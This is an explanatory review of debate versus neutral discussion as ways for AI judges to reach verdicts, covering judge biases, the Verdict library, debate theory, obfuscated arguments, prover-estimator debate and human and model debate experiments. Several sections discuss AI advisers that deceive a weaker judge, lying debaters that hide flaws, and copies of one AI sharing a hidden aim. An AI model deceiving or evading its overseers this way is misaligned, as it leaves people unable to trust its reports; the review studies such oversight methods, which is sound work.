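# Debate as a judging procedure: do opposing advocates produce more reliable verdicts than neutral discussion?

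## What do a debate unit and a conversational unit do?

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates a piece of work, most often another model's answer to a question. It may decide whether the answer is right, whether it is better than a rival answer, or how polite it is on a five-point scale. Developers use these judges to grade chatbots, to block bad answers before a customer sees them, and to supply the reward when training new models. The judge may work alone, or other agents (further calls to a language model, each with its own instructions) may discuss the work first. In a debate, these agents argue opposing positions before the judge. In a neutral discussion, they exchange views without having to defend a side, and may come to agree. People have long used debate in courtrooms and discussion in committees. Software libraries now offer both as ready-made units for AI judging, but which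 one leads to more reliable verdicts is still an open question.

### The faults of a single judge

People add agents because a single judge has known faults. One is position bias, where the verdict depends on the order of the answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gives the example of two answers to whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger. A judge with this bias may prefer the right answer in one order and the wrong one when the order is reversed. Another fault is length bias, which most papers call verbosity bias. It is a preference for the longer answer even when that answer is less clear or less accurate. In the paper's example, the only addition to the wrong answer is the padding "As we all know, in mathematics".

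Inconsistency is a simpler fault, in which the same judge gives two different verdicts on the same prompt. It also makes bias harder to measure, since some verdicts would have changed anyway, so Lukassen and colleagues send every original prompt twice. Suppose 97 of 100 verdicts stay the same when the prompt is repeated, and 90 stay the same when the answers are swapped. The swap then accounts for about seven of the ten changes, and chance for the other three.

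Position bias has eased in some recent judges. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested hardly change their verdicts when the answers swap places, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured an average position bias of only 0.020 across three Anthropic judges. The evidence on length bias is less consistent. *Reliability without Validity* found length effects an order of magnitude smaller than those in work from around 2023, but it used one grading rubric and one way of varying length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the direction of the bias differs between model families. Three judges, including a Llama model, favoured padded answers, while Anthropic's Claude mildly favoured shorter ones and OpenAI's GPT-4o was close to neutral. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that position and length bias both persist in judges that assess images as well as text, length bias more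 strongly.

Adding a step to a judging procedure does not always fix the problem it targets. Swapping the positions of the answers is a common remedy for position bias, yet in *Judging the Judges* it lowered three models' scores by between 6.5 and 11.1 percentage points on deliberately misleading test items. Debate and discussion are far more elaborate than a swap, and they need the same kind of test.

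### How Verdict builds a judge

*Verdict* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) presents an open-source library for building judges out of several model calls. Kalra and Tang call this scaling "judge-time compute", which means spending more computation on the verdict. The library's documentation gives the reasons for this as the faults above, as well as badly calibrated confidence and sensitivity to tone and style.

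The basic part is the unit, which is typically one call to a language model, with a prompt, a choice of model and a required form for the reply, such as a score from one to five or a yes or no. The prompt has slots, which the library fills with the material under judgment or with the output of an earlier unit. The prompt is an agent's only source of information about the case. A layer groups units and can run several copies of them, a block is a larger assembly, and a pipeline runs the whole system from first step to last.

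One of the library's sample judges looks for hallucinations, meaning statements that a model has made up. One unit decides whether the answer contains a hallucination and explains why, and a second unit checks the decision and explanation. The library runs three copies of this pair, for a total of six model calls, and a last unit takes the most common result. No unit argues against another. Another sample judge scores the politeness of a customer-support conversation, then uses a second call to check whether the explanation refers correctly to the conversation. The stated aim is to economize by replacing one call to a slow reasoning model with two calls to a small model.

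Kalra and Tang define two further units for agents that talk to each other. A conversational unit reads what has come before and writes the next turn of the conversation. A debate unit, meant for arguing opposing stances, is a subclass of the conversational unit, which means it inherits whatever that unit does and may add to it. The verdict comes from a judge unit at the end, or from several judge units and a vote. In one design pictured in the documentation, three pairs of models hold separate debates, and the pipeline then combines the outcomes.

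The first version of the paper, from February 2025, reports state-of-the-art or nearly state-of-the-art results for Verdict judges on content moderation, fact-checking and hallucination detection. A reworded abstract claims only performance "competitive with" much larger judges, and OpenAI's o1 models scored higher than Verdict judges on JudgeBench, a test of judges on difficult answers. These results are for judges built with the library in general, so they don't show what a debate unit adds to a conversational one. They are also old by the standards of the field. The sample code calls GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and the library's 0.2.7 release dates from July 2025 (Kalra, 2025, *verdict 0.2.7*).

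### One question under both procedures

Take a small invented case. A museum's information sheet states that the museum opens at ten on weekdays and that it closes on public holidays. A visitor asks a chatbot whether she can come on Monday 25 December, and the chatbot replies that she can, from ten o'clock. A judge has to decide whether this answer is correct according to the sheet. (It is not.)

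In a debate, one agent's prompt instructs it to argue that the chatbot's answer is correct, and the other's instructs it to argue that the answer is wrong. These stances are assigned, so each agent defends its position whatever it believes. (A stance is chosen if the agent picks its own position.) Both prompts contain the sheet, the question and the chatbot's answer, and usually state a goal. Under the rules in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the debaters' goal is to win by persuading the judge.

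The first agent opens by writing that 25 December falls on a Monday, that Monday is a weekday, and that the sheet lists ten o'clock for weekdays. The second agent, whose prompt now includes this speech, answers that Christmas Day is a public holiday and that the sheet lists the museum as closed on public holidays. In the next round, the first agent must keep defending the chatbot's answer with little to support it. It might write that Christmas does not appear by name on the sheet. The second agent replies once more, and the judge unit receives the question, the answer and the full transcript, with each speech labelled by side.

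Designs differ in whether the debaters take turns. In Oracle's *Debate with Judge*, a worked example for another software library, they do, and the judge then names a winner and gives its confidence, the key points and its reasoning. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), both agents speak at the same time in each round, so neither can read the other's speech before writing its own. A bigger choice is whether the judge also gets the information sheet. In many experiments it does not, a setting known as hidden evidence. The judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) has not read the story that the debaters are arguing about. It sees the question, two possible answers, the name of the debater arguing for each, and the transcript. The system marks a quotation in the transcript as verified only if it matches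 the story word for word. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) uses nearly the same prompt for its reading tasks and puts the two answers in random order, a sensible guard against position bias.

In a neutral discussion of the museum case, the two agents get the same sheet, question and answer as the debaters, but both prompts contain the same instruction, to discuss whether the answer is correct. The first agent may write exactly what the first debater wrote, that Monday is a weekday and the museum opens at ten. The second agent reads this and is free to agree, add something or object. If it notices the line about public holidays, the first agent can concede, and the judge receives a correct account that both agents accept, with the reason for it. If neither agent notices the line, they agree on the wrong verdict, and the judge receives a transcript that contains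 nothing against the chatbot's answer. The judge might still catch the mistake if it can read the sheet, but otherwise it has very little chance.

The two runs use the same model, material, number of turns and judge, and differ in a line or two of each agent's instructions. Opposing instructions alone can make two conversational units debate. In the Verdict paper, Kalra and Tang describe their debate example as built from conversational units, even though the library has a unit named for debate. Two debate units told to talk the matter through would presumably hold a discussion. Anyone who wants to know which procedure a system uses therefore has to read its prompts, not just the names of its units.

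### Four procedures to compare

Two more procedures serve as baselines. In consultancy, one agent argues unopposed for one answer. In answer-only judging, the judge sees the question and a proposed answer but no arguments. The table lists all four procedures and the number of model calls each would need for the museum case if every agent spoke twice.

| Procedure | Who writes before the verdict | What the judge reads besides the question and answer | Model calls |
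|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two agents with opposing positions | Arguments for and against | 5 |
| Neutral discussion | Two agents with no side to defend | A conversation, perhaps ending in agreement | 5 |
| Consultancy | One agent with one position | Arguments for that position only | 3 |
| Answer-only judging | Nobody | Nothing | 1 |

Comparing debate with consultancy, answer-only judging and neutral discussion tests three different things. If debate beats consultancy, judges do better when they hear opposing advocates than when they hear only one. If debate beats answer-only judging, the procedure as a whole improves verdicts, but debate uses five calls and answer-only judging uses one, so the gain may come from the arguments or merely from the extra computation. Only a comparison with neutral discussion isolates the effect of opposition, and only if the experimenters hold the model,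 the material and the number of turns fixed.

Real experiments seldom fit the table exactly. The main baseline in Elasky and colleagues' experiments is open consultancy, where the agent chooses the answer it argues for. Their debates use a proposer-critic format. One agent gives an answer and defends it, and a second agent assesses that answer for the judge and may agree with it. The condition closest to answer-only judging shows the judge the problem and the proposer's solution without any speeches. In a separate test, the judge model has to solve the problem itself, which measures how hard the task is and involves no judging.

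"Multi-agent debate" is the usual label for several models exchanging answers, and it covers both true debates and neutral discussions. A result reported for "debate" may therefore come from a system in which no agent had a side and no judge was present. Elasky and colleagues distinguish debate before a judge from methods in which models discuss in turn and then take a majority vote.

### How to score a judge

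The obvious measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right. But a judge can be right more often than not without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If 608 of 1,000 proposed answers are right, a judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 60.8%.

Macro-F1 penalises this. It rests on two scores, one for how well the judge identifies right answers and one for how well it identifies wrong ones. Each is an F1 score, which combines precision P (of the answers the judge put in this class, the share that belong there) and recall R (of the answers that belong there, the share the judge found):

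F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The judge that accepts everything has a precision of 0.608 and a recall of 1 for right answers, which gives an F1 of 0.756. Its F1 for wrong answers is 0 because it never identifies one. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.378. Elasky and colleagues chose this measure because the share of right answers varied between their settings, and because consultancy tends to make a judge agree with the agent it has heard, and a judge that does this can still score well on accuracy.

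Two other measures go further. Youden's J, familiar from medical testing, is the share of right answers that the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers that it rejects, minus one. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no connection with the truth scores 0. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between verdict and truth, and runs from −1 to 1. With a for right answers accepted, b for right answers rejected, c for wrong answers accepted and d for wrong answers rejected, it is

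(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

When a judge gives only one kind of verdict, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which statisticians by convention count as 0.

Suppose three judges assess the same 1,000 answers, of which 608 are right and 392 are wrong. The selective judge accepts 400 of the right answers and rejects 208 of the wrong ones.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Youden's J | Matthews correlation |
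|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 60.8% | 0.378 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50.0% | 0.494 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective | 60.8% | 0.593 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The first and third judges have the same accuracy, though only the third can tell right answers from wrong ones. Their macro-F1 scores differ, but the coin also scores well above the judge that accepts everything, even though neither has any information about the answers. A procedure could therefore raise a judge's macro-F1 by more than 0.1 just by making it accept fewer answers, without making it any better at telling right from wrong. Youden's J and the Matthews correlation would stay at zero. Macro-F1 results are easier to trust when a paper also reports how often the judge accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, as Elasky and colleagues do.

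## Why might opposing arguments inform a judge better than a neutral account?

A judge who knows less than the agents can ask them what they think, but often has no way to find out whether they are honest and careful. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed making the agents compete instead. The paper was concerned with training models, which developers often do by having people rate a model's answers. That method stops working once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

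### A game that a liar should lose

In the debate game, two agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one agent gains, the other loses. A debater who overlooks an opponent's mistake may therefore lose because of it, a penalty that an agent in a neutral discussion doesn't face.

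Opposing arguments help the judge only if it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. If this holds, a lying agent loses to a competent opponent, so honesty is the best strategy for both. They illustrate the claim with a game in which two players, but not the judge, see a photograph of a cat or a dog. Each player may reveal one pixel to the judge. Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who must argue for a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie to defend the first, and it must also fit everything around it. When he runs out of plausible replies, Alice reveals her pixel and wins.

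Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but they left formal experiments to others. They describe the central claim as empirical, so it may hold in some settings and fail in others.

### How a large question becomes a small one

The other part of the argument is that debate narrows the question the judge has to settle. Suppose the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. By then the judge has to settle only a fact about passports, and the agents haven't had to discuss the beaches or the time of year. If Alice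 drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii instead, she loses, because Bali was good enough to counter Alaska.

A neutral account would list the considerations and leave the judge to weigh them. A debate follows a single line through the tree of all possible arguments and replies. That line can represent the whole tree because each agent picks its strongest reply at every turn. If Alaska had a worse drawback than the one Bob raised, he would have raised that one instead. This works only if both agents debate well. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go, where an amateur can estimate which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game, without understanding the moves.

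Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, apply debate to a large change to a computer program. One agent writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value, and the author traces through the function to defend it. The reviewer then attacks a step in the trace that relies on a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can check the version in a minute without reading the rest of the code. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likens this narrowing of the dispute to "factored cognition", in which a person splits a difficult task into pieces small enough to solve.

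### What the complexity result proves

Irving and colleagues made the argument precise with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they need. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, a program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent supplies an answer and a proof, and the judge only checks them, the class becomes NP, which includes puzzles that are slow to solve but quick to check.

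Now let Bob reply once to Alice. Write q for the question, x for Alice's statement, y for Bob's reply and H for the judge's decision. Alice can win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

or in words, if she has some statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Every further turn adds another layer to the formula. If the number of turns may grow in step with the length of the question (again polynomially), the class becomes PSPACE, which covers every question that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

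Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. Subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. For numbers up to 2 to the power of 100, a hundred halvings leave a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. With some addition and subtraction and one easy test, the judge has verified a count that would take far too long to make directly.

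The theorem assumes perfect play by agents with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call these results analogies only. Opposition is also not the only way to reach PSPACE. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a judge who can toss coins and question a single untrusted agent can reach it too, though his method rewrites the question as algebra and so doesn't carry over to human judgment, which nobody can write as a formula. A more important limit for the comparison with neutral discussion is that the theorem concerns agents the judge cannot trust. In theory, debate lets the judge get the answer without trusting either agent, but an honest agent with the same computing power could just state it.

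### The experiment with handwritten digits

The 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, instead of language. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from only four or six of its lit pixels, chosen at random. In the debate, one agent claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing lit pixels. They could not misreport a pixel, but the dishonest agent could choose misleading ones. Both agents were search programs that could test thousands of continuations against the judge before each move.

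The table gives the judge's accuracy on random pixels and the share of debates that the honest agent won, averaged over who moved first.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its claim | Debate, claims fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With fixed claims, the judge compared only the two digits in dispute. This was easier than choosing among ten, but the scoring was strict because the liar won if any of the nine false digits succeeded. The gap between the last two columns comes largely from committing the liar to one false digit.

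These gains are large, but they are measured against randomly chosen evidence. In the debate, an informed agent picked half of the pixels to reveal the truth, and that alone might have raised accuracy. An honest agent picking all six, with no opponent, might have done better still. Irving and colleagues did not test this, so the experiment can't separate the value of opposition from the value of informed help. It does show that an honest agent can win against an adversary with full access to the judge. The liar's successes clustered on a few digits, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the rules allowed agents to reveal only lit pixels. An honest agent could not disprove an 8 by revealing a dark spot where an 8 would have ink.

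### The economists' case for advocates

Economists had studied the same problem with lobbyists and litigants in place of AI agents. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. In their model the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but cannot invent one.

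Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows which subjects the facts concern and what each party wants. A buyer who sees no mileage in a car advertisement can assume that the mileage is high, so every seller whose car has lower mileage than buyers would assume has a reason to publish it. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough, because the parties may all prefer to hide the same fact. It can be enough if the parties' interests conflict strongly. When every fact that hurts one party helps the other, somebody always wants to reveal it, and the decision-maker no longer needs to know what to ask.

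Assigned stances create this conflict. In the museum case from the previous section, the line about public holidays hurts the agent defending the chatbot's answer, so the other agent has a strong reason to quote it. The weakness is that a language model can invent a quotation, which is why the word-for-word quotation check in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* matters so much to its design. Irving and colleagues also assume that evidence can be checked, and remark that debating how a coin landed is useless if the coin stays hidden.

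*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) drops the assumption that claims can be verified and lets perfectly informed but biased experts send any message they like. A single expert withholds a good deal of information, and adding a second helps only if the two are biased in opposite directions. Two copies of one language model could well share a bias, unless their instructions give them opposing ones.

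These models suppose that the parties already have the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who would go to the trouble of finding them, and theirs is the argument that most directly compares two advocates with one neutral investigator. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. A health authority may close a hospital ward, expand it or leave it alone. Searching for reasons to close it has a 40% chance of finding any, and so does searching for reasons to expand it. Reasons on one side only will change the decision, while reasons on both sides cancel out and leave the ward as it is. The authority can't observe the effort of searching, so it pays only when the decision changes. (Paying for no change would reward an investigator who never looked.)

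A neutral investigator who searches one side has a 40% chance of being paid. If she searches both, she is paid only when exactly one search succeeds, which has a probability of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. The second search raises her chance of payment by only eight percentage points, and it could cancel out what she has already found. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the second would add nothing. If each side instead has its own advocate, who is paid only when the decision goes that advocate's way, searching raises an advocate's chance of payment from zero to 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, even when the other advocate is also searching. This gain is three times what the neutral investigator gets from her second search.

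This argument depends on paying advocates by outcome. If the authority could observe the evidence and pay for it directly, it would seem to need advocates less, although *Partisan Advocates* considers such contracts and still finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones. The parallel with AI is closest when developers train debaters by rewarding them for winning. An agent that is only prompted to argue one side earns no reward for a longer search, though the prompt may still direct its attention to evidence it would otherwise skip. Psychologists have used mock courts to test whether people search harder as advocates.

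### What the judge loses when agents have assigned sides

An honest adviser gives the judge both its reasons and its opinion. If an honest adviser who is right nine times out of ten tells an undecided judge that the chatbot's answer about the museum is wrong, the judge can be 90% sure of that without following any of the reasoning. Assigned advocates take opposite positions whatever the truth is, so the judge learns nothing from which side each one takes. Even if both privately think the answer is wrong, the judge still hears one speech on each side and has to work out from the arguments what either advocate could have told it directly.

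The original game avoids some of this loss. Irving and colleagues let the agents choose their answers, including the same one, so neither has to lie and the judge can see when they agree. They assigned roles only for their experiments. A debate built from fixed opposing prompts doesn't give the agents this choice.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how far the judge can trust a neutral adviser. The following model is an illustration. An adviser is honest with probability 1 − m, and an honest adviser leads the judge to the right verdict with probability q. With probability m the adviser is dishonest and misleads the judge with probability s. The judge's accuracy with the neutral adviser is then

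(1 − m)q + m(1 − s)

Let d be the judge's accuracy after a debate. Debate is better only if d is larger than this sum, and as long as q + s is greater than 1, the two are equal when

m = (q − d) / (q + s − 1)

If q and s are both 0.9 and d is 0.76, the break-even value of m is 0.14 / 0.8, or 0.175. The judge therefore does better by asking the adviser directly if the adviser is dishonest in fewer than 17.5% of cases. With the neutral adviser, accuracy is 82% at 10% dishonesty and only 66% at 30%. Other values of q, s and d move the break-even point a good deal.

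| Accuracy with honest adviser (q) | Success of dishonest adviser (s) | Accuracy after debate (d) | Break-even dishonesty (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 17.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 6.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 28.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 5.7% |

The arguments for debate concern different terms in this formula. Irving and colleagues worry about m, since an adviser more capable than its judge could deceive the judge without being caught. Dewatripont and Tirole focus on effort. A neutral adviser who stops searching early has a lower q, and if q falls below d, debate does better even when every adviser is honest.

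The model assumes one neutral adviser, but a discussion has at least two, and an honest agent might expose a dishonest one. That protection is weak if both agents are copies of the same AI system with the same hidden aim. The model also treats d as fixed, although d depends on the judge, the topic and the debaters' skill. The hardest quantity to estimate is m, because a judge who could reliably spot dishonest advisers would have little need for debate.

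### Lies that nobody can locate

A judge will reach a high d only if the central claim holds, and it can fail because of either the judge or the honest debater. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge takes for granted, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. The researchers suggested using several judges and a majority vote, giving more weight to better judges, or training people to judge. A debater may also win through rhetoric alone.

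A more fundamental problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 as obfuscated arguments, arises even with a perfect judge. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many parts so that neither side can tell which part is false. The honest debater knows that a flaw exists but can't point to it.

The standard example again uses prime numbers. Take a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters can use a fast test, called Miller-Rabin, to learn that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice claims that the number is prime anyway. She divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows she is lying, but to show it he has to pick a range that does contain a factor. Finding one is so hard for numbers of this size that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty. If he guesses, he will probably pick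 a range where Alice's claim is true. She then divides that range, and the debate ends when the judge confirms that some small range has no factors, as she said.

When Irving and colleagues used halved ranges to count primes, Bob always knew which half was false, because the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power. Without that power, a lie can be easier to tell than to refute. It isn't enough for Bob to say that there is a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation also arose in Barnes's experiments without anyone constructing it from number theory.

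One remedy, known as doubly-efficient debate, requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check. An efficient honest debater can then always win. In the programming example, though, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. This gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that the judge and debaters need to look at only a small part of the argument.

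### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also narrow the dispute step by step, but they change the opponent's role. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts as before. Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She breaks that part down, and the process repeats until they reach a small claim that human judgment can settle. Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error if she got its direction right, and loses the same amount if she got it wrong.

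Suppose exactly one of ten parts is false and neither agent knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a part that is true, where Bob is off by only 0.1. If she does the same with ten smaller parts, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Hiding the flaw from both sides no longer helps Alice, because she can't show that any particular probability is unreasonable. In the general proof, Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth, using not too much more computation than she does.

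An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires provability and stability. Provability means that she can correctly answer every part of the argument that the debate might reach. Stability means that the conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of the parts. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of coming out wrong when each part has a probability of at most ε of coming out wrong.

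If 20 of 30 studies find a drug effective, the claim that most studies do has a ρ of 4, because five of those 20, a quarter, would have to be overturned to lose the majority. A proof with ten essential steps has a ρ of 10, since an error in any step ruins it. The method therefore works well for arguments from many independent pieces of evidence but badly for long chains of reasoning. The procedure rejects a true claim if the only way to break it down is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, because the procedure can't tell a true claim from a false one when both rest on unstable arguments.

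The guarantees also weaken quickly as the breakdown gains levels. An honest prover is guaranteed an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d here is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for a ρ of 10, on a scale where the largest reward in a round is 1. Training could easily miss a signal that small. The amount of computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3k) for k parts at each step, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper also defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail. Three authors who joined later found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper dates from July 2026.

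This reply is only a partial defense of the central claim. It also departs somewhat from the courtroom picture of two advocates, because the estimator succeeds by giving accurate probabilities and has no fixed side to defend. But the game is still zero-sum, which gives the estimator a strong reason to be accurate that an agent in an ordinary neutral discussion may lack.

Training real models this way has not gone well so far. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages and used stronger models to check the final claims. The agents became no more truthful and settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or gave it no useful information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn in training, and deny that the small size of their models is the whole explanation.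 But they started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and a prover with only about a billion parameters may often fail the provability condition. They also trained the estimator directly on the correct answers, whereas in the theory it competes with the prover for reward. Their result is a reason for caution about using the method in practice, but it does not contradict the theorem.

Better evidence would have to come from tasks where obfuscation can occur. In an online comment, Irving wrote that experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments have been too weak to detect the problem, and called for more human studies and for datasets that probe such arguments. An experiment in which the honest debater can always find the decisive passage may therefore make debate look more reliable than it would be on harder questions.

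## Does debate beat hearing only one side?

In most experiments, human judges who hear a debate are more accurate than those who hear a single advocate, typically by about ten percentage points. The design of these experiments favors debate, however, because the judge usually can't read the source that the debaters are arguing about, and the single advocate, called the consultant, has to defend the wrong answer about half the time.

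Most of the early work used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The texts are mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, old and obscure enough that few judges will have read them. Researchers usually keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

### Two experiments that found no gain

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories. For each question, they wrote one argument for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, each with up to three short passages from the story as evidence. Writers earned a 10-cent bonus whenever an argument for a right answer convinced a judge, and 50 cents when an argument for a wrong answer did, since wrong answers are harder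 to defend.

The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to search the story. They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the passages that the writers had picked for both answers, and the story with both the passages and the arguments. On the roughly half of the questions whose wrong answers were most reliably tempting, adding the passages raised accuracy from 68.0% to 73.3%, but adding the arguments as well didn't help (71.7%). In a later survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them because they were too misleading.

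These writers worked separately and did not respond to each other's arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether adding a round of counter-arguments would help. The researchers also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them five minutes with the story for each judgment. Judges who had read the arguments and counter-arguments chose the right answer 72.2% of the time and the wrong one 20.7% of the time, and abstained on the rest. Judges who had only the story and the passages were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the ratio of right to wrong answers was the same with and without the arguments.

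Neither experiment had a consultancy condition, so neither shows whether hearing two sides is better than hearing one. Their baseline was also demanding, because it already contained the evidence that the advocates had found. The experiments tested whether advocates' prose helps a judge who has that evidence and can look at the source, and the results showed no sign that it does.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

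Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran the first experiment of this kind to find a clear benefit from debate. It differed from earlier experiments in two large ways. The judges could not open the story at all, and the baseline was consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one advocate.

The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the system highlighted for the judge. A consultant, whose answer was equally likely to be right or wrong, had double these limits, so the judge could read the same amount per round in both procedures. After every round, the judge commented, gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

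Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The reported p-value is 0.04, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 20 percentage points. The study had no answer-only condition, but the judges' opening probabilities serve much the same purpose. In 91% of debates they were between 45% and 55%, so the judges began with almost no idea of the answer.

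The debates were also shorter, at 2.7 rounds on average against 4.0 for consultancies. The researchers ranked judges by a score that rewards accuracy, honest confidence and speed:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally assigned to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the session. A judge who says 50% at once scores −1. Before the penalty for time, giving the right answer 90% scores about −0.15 and giving it 10% scores about −3.3, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The average score was −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies, so judges in the consultancies would have scored better on average by saying 50% at once.

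The difference came mostly from evidence that dishonest consultants left out. They deceived the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote a passage that a debater hides. In the debates that judges got wrong, the most common fault, at 46%, was that the honest debater had missed important evidence in the story.

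When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Human judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater, quoting about a third as much new text per round as the humans did and often repeating itself. It was even worse at deceiving judges, and debate has little to add when a lone advocate can't do that. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one, perhaps because its lies were easy to spot.

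Michael and colleagues began running debates in February 2023 but only developed the consultancy condition in June, and the set of participants changed in between. They ran partial checks for the effect of these differences, but the ten-point gap by itself would be fairly weak evidence for debate.

### Model debaters who could argue

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues found a gap of the same size with far more judgments. Their debaters and consultants were GPT-4-Turbo models that drafted 16 versions of every speech and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. The judges again could not see the story, and every transcript was limited to 900 words, so extra text in the debates cannot explain the gap.

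In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Some judges only read a finished transcript, while others could question the debaters or the consultant. In both versions, judges were more accurate with debate than with a consultant. Being able to ask questions made no difference to accuracy in debate.

| Judge | Answer-only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
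| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human answer-only figure comes from a separate batch of 480 judgments on 24 other questions, so the comparison with it is less exact, but a gain of 28 points is too large for a difference between batches to explain. People also judged more accurately with consultancy than with the answers alone, even though half the consultants were defending a wrong answer. Those consultants still had to quote the story accurately, so a judge who knew nothing about it could learn something from them.

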